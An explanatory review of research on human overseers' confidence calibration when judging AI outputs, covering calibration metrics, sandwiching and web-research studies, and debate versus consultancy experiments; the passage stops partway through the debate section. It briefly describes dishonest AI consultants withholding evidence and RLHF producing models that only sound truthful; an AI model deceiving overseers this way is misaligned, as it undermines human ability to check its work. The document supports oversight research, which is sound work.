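# Calibration of human overseers' confidence when judging AI reasoning and outputs

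## What does it mean for an overseer's confidence to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

Calibration is the agreement between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. Psychologists have studied calibration in memory, perception and general knowledge since the nineteenth century. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe the typical finding as overconfidence, meaning that people state higher probabilities than their accuracy supports. The same question now arises for the overseers, or judges, who check the work of AI systems. Developers and researchers ask them to decide whether an AI's output is correct, or whether it is better than another output, and often ask how sure they are.

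In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to judge a language model's answers. For example, a participant reads a physics question about what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 answers "velocity" and explains why. The participant, who probably has no training in physics, states the probability that the answer is right, and does the same for 40 questions in total. Suppose the participant says 90% on ten of them. If nine of those ten answers are correct, the participant's confidence is calibrated at that level. If only six are correct, the participant is overconfident, and anyone who relies on the 90% will accept four wrong answers when they expected one.

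### Where overseers' confidence is used

Many such judgements are used to train AI models, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people score or compare a model's responses. A record of which of two responses is better is called a preference label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these labels, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces a model that only sounds truthful. Some labelling schemes therefore collect confidence with each label. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which is about testing automated evaluators of AI agents, annotators mark every comparison as a guess, a leaning or a certainty.

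Developers have reason to use that information to drop doubtful labels or give them less weight, since *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites several findings that noisy or flipped preference labels degrade the trained model. Filters can also use signals other than confidence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) infers each annotator's reliability from the pattern of everyone's labels and discards comparisons that it predicts to be ties. But the choice of filter matters. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

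Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully check themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a dependency trap in which people most want an AI's help where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet need human judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there. Confidence matters here because an organisation can use it to decide when to call in an expert. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies this rule to AI judges, accepting a verdict when the judge is confident and escalating it otherwise, and warns that confident errors are a reason not to make any automated judge the sole arbiter of consequential decisions. Such a rule would also miss a human overseer's confident errors. Formal work on oversight also needs information about human error. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive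 Proof* (2026) depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly.

Debate is one proposal for scalable oversight, in which two AIs or people argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In a study by Michael and colleagues, the judges had not read the story under discussion and saw only arguments and short quotations from it. In each round they divided 100% between the two answers, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty for another round, so their confidence also determined how much evidence they saw. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is usually wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it believes is correct. Recchia and colleagues trace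 that term to a 2024 proposal by Roger, in which the judge's stated probability serves as the adviser's training reward, with no reward model in between. An overconfident judge would then give too much reward for a wrong answer.

### Calibration, discrimination and their formulas

An overseer is calibrated if verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Overconfidence means that stated confidence exceeds accuracy, and underconfidence is the reverse. Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well an overseer's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, or correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. Fleming and Lau call the two properties metacognitive bias and metacognitive sensitivity, and warn that researchers often conflate them.

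The commonest measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the verdicts into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right|$$

Here N is the number of verdicts, M is the number of bins, and n_m, conf_m and acc_m are the size, average confidence and accuracy of bin m. Because the formula takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, an ECE above zero may come from overconfidence, underconfidence or both.

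The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a judge who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score is also strictly proper, as Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, explains: people get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

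$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{n_m}{N}(\text{acc}_m-\overline{\text{acc}})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\overline{\text{acc}}\,(1-\overline{\text{acc}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies across confidence levels, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy (written with a bar) and is greatest when the overseer is right half the time.

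### Two judges compared

Judge A reports 90% confidence on 50 answers and gets 40 right, and reports 60% confidence on another 50 and gets 30 right. Judge B reports 70% confidence on all 100 answers and gets 70 right, so the two are equally accurate.

Judge A's confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 on half of the verdicts and match on the other half, so the ECE is 0.05. For the Brier score, the 90% verdicts contribute 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 = 8.5 and the 60% verdicts contribute 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 12. Dividing the total, 20.5, by 100 verdicts gives 0.205. Combining the three parts of the score gives the same result, 0.005 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.205.

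| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts right | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.21 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.005 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on verdicts at 80% confidence or above | 80% | no verdicts kept |

Judge B is perfectly calibrated, but B's confidence does not help identify which verdicts are wrong. Suppose a laboratory can have an expert review only 50 answers. If it sends the 50 on which Judge A reported 60% confidence, the expert will find 20 of A's 30 mistakes. With Judge B, the laboratory would have to choose 50 verdicts at random, which would contain about 15 mistakes.

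The last row of the table is selective accuracy, the accuracy of the verdicts that remain after dropping those below a confidence threshold. It matters most to someone who filters labels, and it should always appear with the share of verdicts kept, since a strict threshold can give high accuracy on very few labels. Judge A's overconfidence causes a problem here too, because a laboratory that believes the 90% expects five errors among the 50 verdicts it keeps and gets ten. Once the laboratory knows this, it can read every "90%" from Judge A as 80%, which lowers the Brier score to 0.20, but no such relabelling would help with Judge B.

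Fleming and Lau imagine a more extreme case in which someone answers 60% of questions correctly, reporting 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every wrong one. By the formulas above, this person's Brier score is 0.262, which is worse than the 0.24 they would get by reporting 60% every time. Yet a confidence threshold between 80% and 90% would remove every error. Confidence can therefore be very useful for filtering even when its Brier score is poor.

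*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution does not depend on direction, so confidence that is always exactly backwards also gets the maximum score. A common alternative is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct case carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance and 0 means perfectly backwards. Ties usually count as one half, which gives Judge A a score of 0.62 and Judge B 0.50. This convention matters with coarse scales. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts ties as zero, which would give Judge B a score of 0.

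Psychologists also adjust for task difficulty, because discrimination partly depends on it. Someone who guesses blindly between two answers is right half the time by luck, and cannot tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, however self-aware they are. The measure d′ (d-prime) expresses how well a person distinguishes the two kinds of case in the task, in units of the noise in their perception. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideally self-aware person would produce the confidence ratings that the real person gave. The ratio meta-d′/d′ measures metacognitive efficiency. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the person judges their own confidence.

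*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on large existing datasets. Both meta-d′ and the AUC for confidence rose steeply as the task became easier, while the ratio meta-d′/d′ fell slightly. So an oversight method that makes outputs easier to judge may raise the AUC without making overseers any better at knowing when they are wrong.

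### Measurement traps

All these measures require known correct answers. A physics question has one, but a preference between two essays may not, so researchers often use agreement among annotators instead. In *PADMÉ*, agreement (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.545 on the 41 pairs for which all three annotators were certain, and 0.270 on the other 109. Confidence was evidently informative, but annotators who share a bias will also agree, so agreement does not show that they are right. Whether confidence can be calibrated also depends on what developers use the labels for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that some work at Anthropic and DeepMind treats annotators' judgements as evidence about a further matter, such as whether a response breaks a rule against giving financial advice. A label used this way can be right or wrong, so confidence in it can be calibrated.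 If, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, some annotators' responses reflect no real opinion, confidence in those responses cannot be calibrated.

Small samples inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated judge says 70% on ten answers, the share they get right will differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average, through luck alone. The ECE adds up absolute gaps, so deviations in opposite directions do not cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated AI model and measured its ECE on samples of 200 predictions in 15 bins. The measured ECE was systematically large, even though the model had no calibration error. The same bias affects the ECEs of the two judges above. A perfectly calibrated judge who said 90% fifty times and 60% fifty times would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, so Judge A's 0.05 is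 weak evidence of miscalibration.

Fewer bins reduce this noise but can conceal real errors. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when saying 90%, and 70% of the time when saying 60%. If the two groups are equally large and share one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75% and the ECE is zero. Separate bins give an ECE of 0.10. Comparing an overseer's average confidence with average accuracy is insufficient for the same reason. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) isolates this comparison, known as calibration-in-the-large, as only one of three terms in the Brier score. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins holding equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates than the usual equal-width bins, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. The Brier score itself doesn't require bins, but Siegert notes that the standard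 estimates of its components are biased and, after binning, may not add up to the score.

Experiments on human oversight are small by these standards, because each verdict takes a person several minutes. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' two studies, participants judged four questions each. Steyvers and colleagues had 40 questions per person and still computed the ECE only for whole groups, because individual data were too sparse. Rahnev found that measures of metacognition need at least 100 trials per person, with reliability falling sharply at 50. Studies of this size can show whether a group of overseers is calibrated overall, but not which of its members are. A group that looks calibrated may consist of overconfident and underconfident people whose errors offset each other.

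The wording of the confidence question can also affect measured calibration. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked judges for a true-or-false verdict on claims about COVID-19 and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. They counted ratings of 0 to 40% as low confidence. But a rating below 50% makes no sense as the probability that the verdict is right, because a judge who thinks a verdict only 30% likely to be right should give the opposite one. Some judges presumably used 0 to mean "I am guessing". They would be right about half the time, and a Brier score that treats their 0 as a probability would average 0.5, twice the penalty for a rating of 50%. Rahman and colleagues plotted the ratings against accuracy and computed Brier scores, so part of the miscalibration they measured may come from how judges read the scale. Such ratings are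 safer for measuring discrimination, which depends only on their order.

Studies also measure different kinds of confidence. Rahman and colleagues collected judges' confidence in their own verdicts, whereas Steyvers and colleagues collected the probability that the AI's answer is right, which can sensibly take any value from 0 to 100%. An overseer who rejects a correct AI answer with 95% confidence has overestimated their own verdict but underestimated the AI, giving it only a 5% chance of being right. "Overconfidence" may therefore mean too much trust in oneself in one study and too much trust in the AI in another. When there are two possible answers, the Brier score is the same for both kinds of confidence, but the ECE and the AUC generally differ.

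Finally, measured calibration depends on how often the AI in the experiment is wrong, which the researchers usually choose. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, though the paper notes that a model trained with RLHF may well be right more often. Recchia and colleagues gave each participant in their first study three questions that the AI had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions evenly across levels of the models' own confidence, which left the models right on only 50 to 63% of them. An overseer who accepts every answer with 90% confidence is overconfident by 40 points if the AI is right half the time, overconfident by 15 points if it is right 75% of the time, and slightly underconfident if it is right 95% of the time. The overseer behaves identically in all three cases, and the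 false acceptance rate (the share of incorrect outputs that the overseer judges correct) is always 100%. A calibration figure from one experiment therefore does not carry over to an AI with a different error rate, and studies that report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs are much easier to compare.

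## How well calibrated are people who check a single AI's answer?

In the simplest form of oversight, one person works with one AI and decides whether to accept its answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using a design called sandwiching. The AI knows more than the non-experts who use it but less than experts in the subject. The non-experts must get reliable answers out of it without expert help, and the researchers then grade the results. If an AI knew more than any expert, everyone would be in the non-experts' position.

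### Accuracy and confidence with a chat assistant

Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU consists largely of exam questions, from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading the story in full. Each participant first answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model, then answered 100 different questions alone. With each answer, they rated the probability that it was right on a five-level scale from 25% (a guess) to 100%. The researchers hired five people per task and excluded one from each group's analysis because that person, without help, had scored far above the others and above the model.

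| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, alone | 57.2% | 54% | −3 points | 6 |
| MMLU, with the model | 75.4% | 80% | +5 points | 12 |
| QuALITY, alone | 48.6% | 38% | −11 points | 17 |
| QuALITY, with the model | 76.8% | 75% | −2 points | 7 |

The model's help made people much more accurate on both tasks, but their calibration got worse on MMLU and better on QuALITY. One possible reason is that people could check the model's claims on QuALITY. Participants asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for it in the story. On MMLU they had no outside sources, and Bowman and colleagues saw them accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible.

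The averages in the table suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people's calibration without help already differed between the two tasks. Help raised confidence by 8 or 9 points more than accuracy on both tasks (26 points versus 18 on MMLU, and 37 versus 28 on QuALITY). Without help, QuALITY participants were clearly underconfident, perhaps because they had only skimmed the story, so raising their confidence more than their accuracy brought the two close together. MMLU participants were nearly calibrated without help, so a similar relative increase made them overconfident.

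These figures are rough. The calibration error in the table, unlike the ECE, gives each of the five confidence levels equal weight. Four people answering 100 questions each give 400 answers. If they had chosen 25% confidence for only ten answers and got eight right, that level alone would have added 11 points to this calibration error but only 1.4 points to the ECE. Chance could also shift accuracy by several points, since the questions people answered with help differed from those they answered alone. The experiment favoured good calibration in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after every question and could learn how far to trust the model.

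### Did participants evaluate the model or defer to it?

Participants said they cross-examined the model, for example by asking it about each option as a separate true-or-false question. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign that long conversations helped on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The pattern recurred in a replication with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered MMLU questions themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise.

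A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. If people who score 57.2% alone on four-option questions guess blindly when they don't know the answer, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they defer to the model on the other 57% of questions, and the model gets 57.2% of those right, as it does overall, their accuracy would be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the observed 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't know. The transcripts also don't rule out that questioning helped, since people may have talked longer about harder questions.

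If the explanation is right, participants needed to be calibrated about their own knowledge but did not need to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. Deferring to the AI when unsure would then stop working as models improve, because it adds nothing to the AI's own accuracy once the AI knows everything its overseer knows.

### Web research and confidence in wrong answers

For their main study, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects in which participants were unlikely to know the answer: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Every question had two options, and participants reported the probability of each option on a slider at three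 points:

1. before seeing any help;
2. after reading an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which acted as an adviser;
3. after about 20 minutes of web research, without using other AI systems.

The adviser argued for the answer it considered correct, as in open consultancy, and was right on 75% of the questions. The researchers told participants only that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the participants also received a list of research questions, written by the same AI, to help them check its answer.

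Final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who always accepted the adviser's answer, without doing any research, would have scored 75%. The web did contain useful information. Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people to do the research without any AI, and two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the adviser's answers. But the ten averaged only 73%, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

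The spread of scores also hints at deference to the adviser. If each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The standard deviation was only 4 points among those who saw the adviser's answers without the list, which suggests that they mostly got the same questions right and wrong. It was 12 points among the ten people without AI.

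Participants became more confident in the adviser's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of 39 people, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. The bonus rewarded accuracy but not calibration, since participants earned the same $15 whether they gave the right answer 51% or 99% confidence.

Participants could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Over the whole procedure, the odds they gave to the adviser's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. For example, someone who moved from 50% to 60% on a wrong answer would move from 50% to about 76% on a right one. The list of research questions did not improve this, since people who received it moved just as far towards wrong answers as the others did, and less far towards right ones.

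Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In theory, further evidence should on average lower the odds a person gives to a false answer, if they correctly judge how likely each finding would be if the answer were true and if it were false. So the participants misjudged how strongly their findings supported the answer. Deference may also have contributed. One participant wrote that they had no choice but to lean towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". That is a reasonable argument for a confidence of about 75%, but it applied equally before the research. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing people who see the AI's answer before their research with people who see it afterwards.

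High confidence in wrong answers does not by itself show poor calibration. This adviser was right 75% of the time, so a participant who gave every answer 75% would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The study mainly measured accuracy and the log-odds of the correct answer, so it gives much better evidence about whether research moved people toward or away from the correct answer than about how overconfident they were, if at all.

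The researchers note that they tested only simple forms of help, with two-option questions and lay judges, and they expect the bias may be weaker where judges are experts or the outputs are easier to evaluate. The evidence about wrong answers also comes from only twelve questions. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people questioned a weaker model in conversation and did no web research. Those without further help scored 69%, again below the model's own 75%.

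### What a failed search for errors is worth

Psychologists distinguish confirmation bias from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Both can lead to the same wrong verdict. An overseer with automation bias may barely check an answer, while one with confirmation bias may check for a long time but search for, or give more weight to, whatever supports it. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that a heavy mental workload makes automation bias worse. Extra time and sources help more with automation bias than with confirmation bias.

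Many of the participants' written explanations described a failure to find anything against the AI's answer. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it had to be correct. How much a failed search should raise confidence depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time, and a search would expose 30% of its errors and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the answer is right should rise to

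$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.81$$

If the search would expose 90% of errors, the same result should raise it to 97%. Participants had reason to think their searches were the weaker kind. Experts asked by Recchia and colleagues thought only 39% of the AI-written research questions for the adviser's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

A theory proposed in 1992 by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky predicts this mistake. They argued that people judge evidence mainly by its strength, meaning how strongly it appears to favour a conclusion, and pay too little attention to its weight, meaning how reliable or plentiful it is. In one of their experiments, people were told that a spun coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in 17 spins are equally good evidence for a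 bias towards heads. Heads lead by three in both cases, which makes the probability of that bias 77%. But people were more confident after three heads in three spins, where the proportion of heads is higher.

The theory predicts overconfidence when evidence is strong but has little weight, and underconfidence when it is weak but has a lot of weight. A fluent AI explanation, followed by a web search that supports several of its claims, looks like strong evidence, but it has little weight if the overseer cannot tell which claim decides the question. The unaided QuALITY participants may have been in the opposite position, with partial impressions of a story that were more informative than the participants realized.

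Confirmation bias can also lead people to reject an AI's correct answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in tournaments with AI teammates. On one type of question, the human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. When one AI agreed with the humans' wrong first answer, their rate of rejecting the other AI's correct suggestion rose to 64.5%, and highly skilled teams were especially susceptible.

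Gor and colleagues measured what the trivia players did, not how confident they said they were, but their results are still useful to compare with the web-research study. The freelancers in that study had little knowledge of their own and became attached to the AI's answer, whereas the trivia players committed to an answer first and gave too much weight to an AI that agreed with it. Asking overseers to answer before they see the AI's output may therefore reduce their deference to the AI without making them better at using evidence.

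### Does overconfidence grow with difficulty?

Many experiments have found that people are more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and often underconfident on very easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same effect in AI models and explains that confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. If the same holds for overseers, they will become more overconfident as developers ask them to check harder work.

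Critics argue that part of the effect is a statistical artefact. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error in people's reports can produce apparent overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data. For example, an overseer might be right 75% of the time on every kind of question and know it, but report confidence that varies randomly between 60% and 90%. Verdicts given at 90% confidence would then look 15 points overconfident, and those given at 60% would look 15 points underconfident, even though the overseer has no general tendency in either direction.

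Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson extended the criticism in 2000. When researchers use the participants' own results to decide which questions are hard, some questions are classed as hard partly because participants happened to get them wrong. This sorting lowers measured accuracy on the hard questions without lowering confidence. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of participants to classify the questions and another to measure calibration.

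Errors in reported confidence can also go only one way at the ends of the scale. On a two-option question, people usually report confidence in their chosen answer between 50% and 100%. If they are guessing, their reports can only be too high. Reports scattered evenly between 50% and 70%, for example, would average 60% and show 10 points of overconfidence. On questions that everyone gets right, reports can only be too low. Overconfidence on hard questions can still do harm, because someone who relies on an overseer's 90% is misled whether the cause is bias or noise. But telling overseers to be less confident would correct a bias without removing random variation in their reports.

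The results with the chat assistant do not fit a simple hard–easy effect. Participants were least accurate and most underconfident on QuALITY without help. They were overconfident only on MMLU with help, where they were much more accurate. How people form their confidence seems to matter in addition to difficulty, and a persuasive assistant can raise confidence even while it makes the task easier.

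The artefact also matters when a study singles out one item. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed people's problem-solving with AI over three waves, reports that on one problem participants' confidence in their ability to verify a solution was 80.0%, while their accuracy was 47.8%. This 32-point gap is large, but one problem isn't enough to tell how well calibrated they are in general. If a problem stands out because people did badly on it, they will usually have been overconfident on it too.

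### How people rate their own work with AI

In related studies, people estimate how well they performed with an AI's help. When they mostly copy the AI's answers, this is close to estimating how often the AI is right. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every problem. They solved 13.0 on average but estimated they had solved 16.5.

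Participants overestimated ChatGPT about as much as they overestimated themselves. They guessed that it would have solved about 18 problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65. In written comments, 59% described relying heavily on the AI, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". The average rating was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The AUC, which measures how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence did no better than chance.

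The first experiment could not establish whether AI causes the overestimation, because its only comparison group was an older sample of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems unaided and showed less bias. Fernandes and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with its own unaided group, and promised both groups extra money for accurate estimates of their scores.

| Second experiment | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
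|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated number solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence rating, right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence rating, wrong answers | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The two groups overestimated their scores by almost the same amount, and their confidence was about equally poor at identifying errors. The second experiment therefore does not support the causal claim in the university's headline about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. AI raised both people's scores and their estimates, leaving an existing overestimate in place. This is still a problem for oversight, because people gave their wrong answers an average rating of 83 with ChatGPT and 73 without it. Someone who kept every answer rated above 80 would probably let through a larger share of the errors made with AI help than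 of those made without it.

In both experiments, participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2. In the second experiment, their confidence was also slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. These correlations are small and rely on self-reported knowledge, which people may overstate. Still, the results give laboratories a reason to test their overseers' calibration instead of assuming that people who know the technology will be well calibrated.

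The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most, while highly skilled people tend to underestimate themselves. Critics argue that, like the hard–easy effect, it can arise statistically, because people with unusually low scores have partly been unlucky and their estimates will naturally be nearer the average. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model that allows for this and found the effect in people working without AI, but not in those using ChatGPT. They caution that AI may have given people similar scores, leaving them equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they did. If so, dismissing the weakest overseers would do less to reduce overconfidence when everyone uses the same assistant.

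People sometimes underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-point final test. On average, every group underestimated its scores, by 0.93 points in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75 in those two groups also suggest better discrimination than on the LSAT problems, although each person's AUC rests on very few answers. Whether people overrate or underrate themselves evidently depends on the task, so it would be unsafe to apply the same correction for "overconfidence with AI" everywhere.

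### Programmers and bookkeepers as overseers

Expert overseers should catch errors that lay judges miss, but they are not necessarily less confident when they miss one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions (statements about what a piece of code should do) written by a language model. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and reported similar confidence in both cases. Poor explanations made matters worse.

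The programmers' confidence was such a poor guide to whether they were right that it would give a laboratory little help in choosing which reviews to send to a second programmer. It is harder to say how overconfident they were, because they rated their confidence on a five-point scale, where a 4 does not correspond to any particular probability. Their overall accuracy also depends on how many of the assertions were correct. It would be 62% if half were, but 72% if nine in ten were.

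A study of bookkeepers has a much larger dataset but gives weaker evidence about calibration. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) analysed 541,621 decisions by 483 professionals who confirmed or corrected an AI's classification of financial transactions. The researchers, who work for the accounting-software company Docyt, did not ask reviewers how confident they were. They treated fast, consistent decisions with few later revisions as a sign of expertise, and counted a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturned it.

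Among reviewers who seldom revised their own decisions, one group's corrections survived 99.2% of the time and another's only 5.2%. Part of this gap arises because the researchers split the groups at 85% survival, calling the lower group overconfident. The expertise scores are more informative. The behavioural measure scored the lower group higher, 76.2 against 70.1, so speed and decisiveness would be a poor substitute for asking reviewers how sure they are. The survival measure also covers only corrections, while reviewers confirmed the AI's classification 71% of the time. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how many of the AI's errors they approved, which matters most for the false acceptance rate.

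## Does watching two AIs debate make judges better calibrated?

The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers on the web often became more confident in an answer after a weak search found nothing against it. In a debate, an opposing AI with knowledge of the subject and an incentive to win looks for the errors instead. If it is good at exposing them, a claim it fails to refute deserves more trust, and judges could become better calibrated as well as more accurate.

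### What an unanswered claim is worth

The calculation for a failed search also applies to a claim that an opponent leaves unanswered. Suppose a judge gives 50% to each of two answers and then hears a claim that would settle the question. If the opponent exposes a false claim with probability r and can never discredit a true one, the probability that an unanswered claim is true is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

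Suppose half of a debater's claims are true and the opponent never challenges a true one. The probability that an unchallenged claim is true is then 91% if the opponent catches 90% of false claims, 59% if it catches 30%, and 50% if it catches none. Judges therefore need some idea of how capable the opponent is. In consultancy there is no opponent, so a false claim stands unless the judge's own questions expose it. A judge who trusts a consultant's unchallenged claims as much as a debater's will be overconfident.

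An opponent can also reveal what an adviser leaves out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that when a consultant shows no contrary evidence, judges struggle to tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In 74% of the consultancies that their judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In Michael and colleagues' study, the figure for human consultants was 52%, and judges said that consultancies felt considerably harder to judge than debates.

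Human consultants in that study quoted more of the story than human debaters did (402 characters per round against 362, out of 500 allowed), yet their judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support everything with evidence. But this requires the opponent to have a turn to reply. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement. In another 8%, the judge switched answers and stopped immediately. Requiring one more round in these cases would be an easy fix.

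### Four experiments with human judges

Two of the experiments used science-fiction stories from QuALITY that only the debaters could read. A tool marked quotations that matched the story, so judges knew which were genuine. In Michael and colleagues' study, 19 people, including 12 members of a university debating team, took turns debating and judging, and GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions. Judges learned the correct answer after every session. Khan and colleagues used only AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. The 21 judges had practised for weeks, and the researchers had selected them from 30 candidates for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

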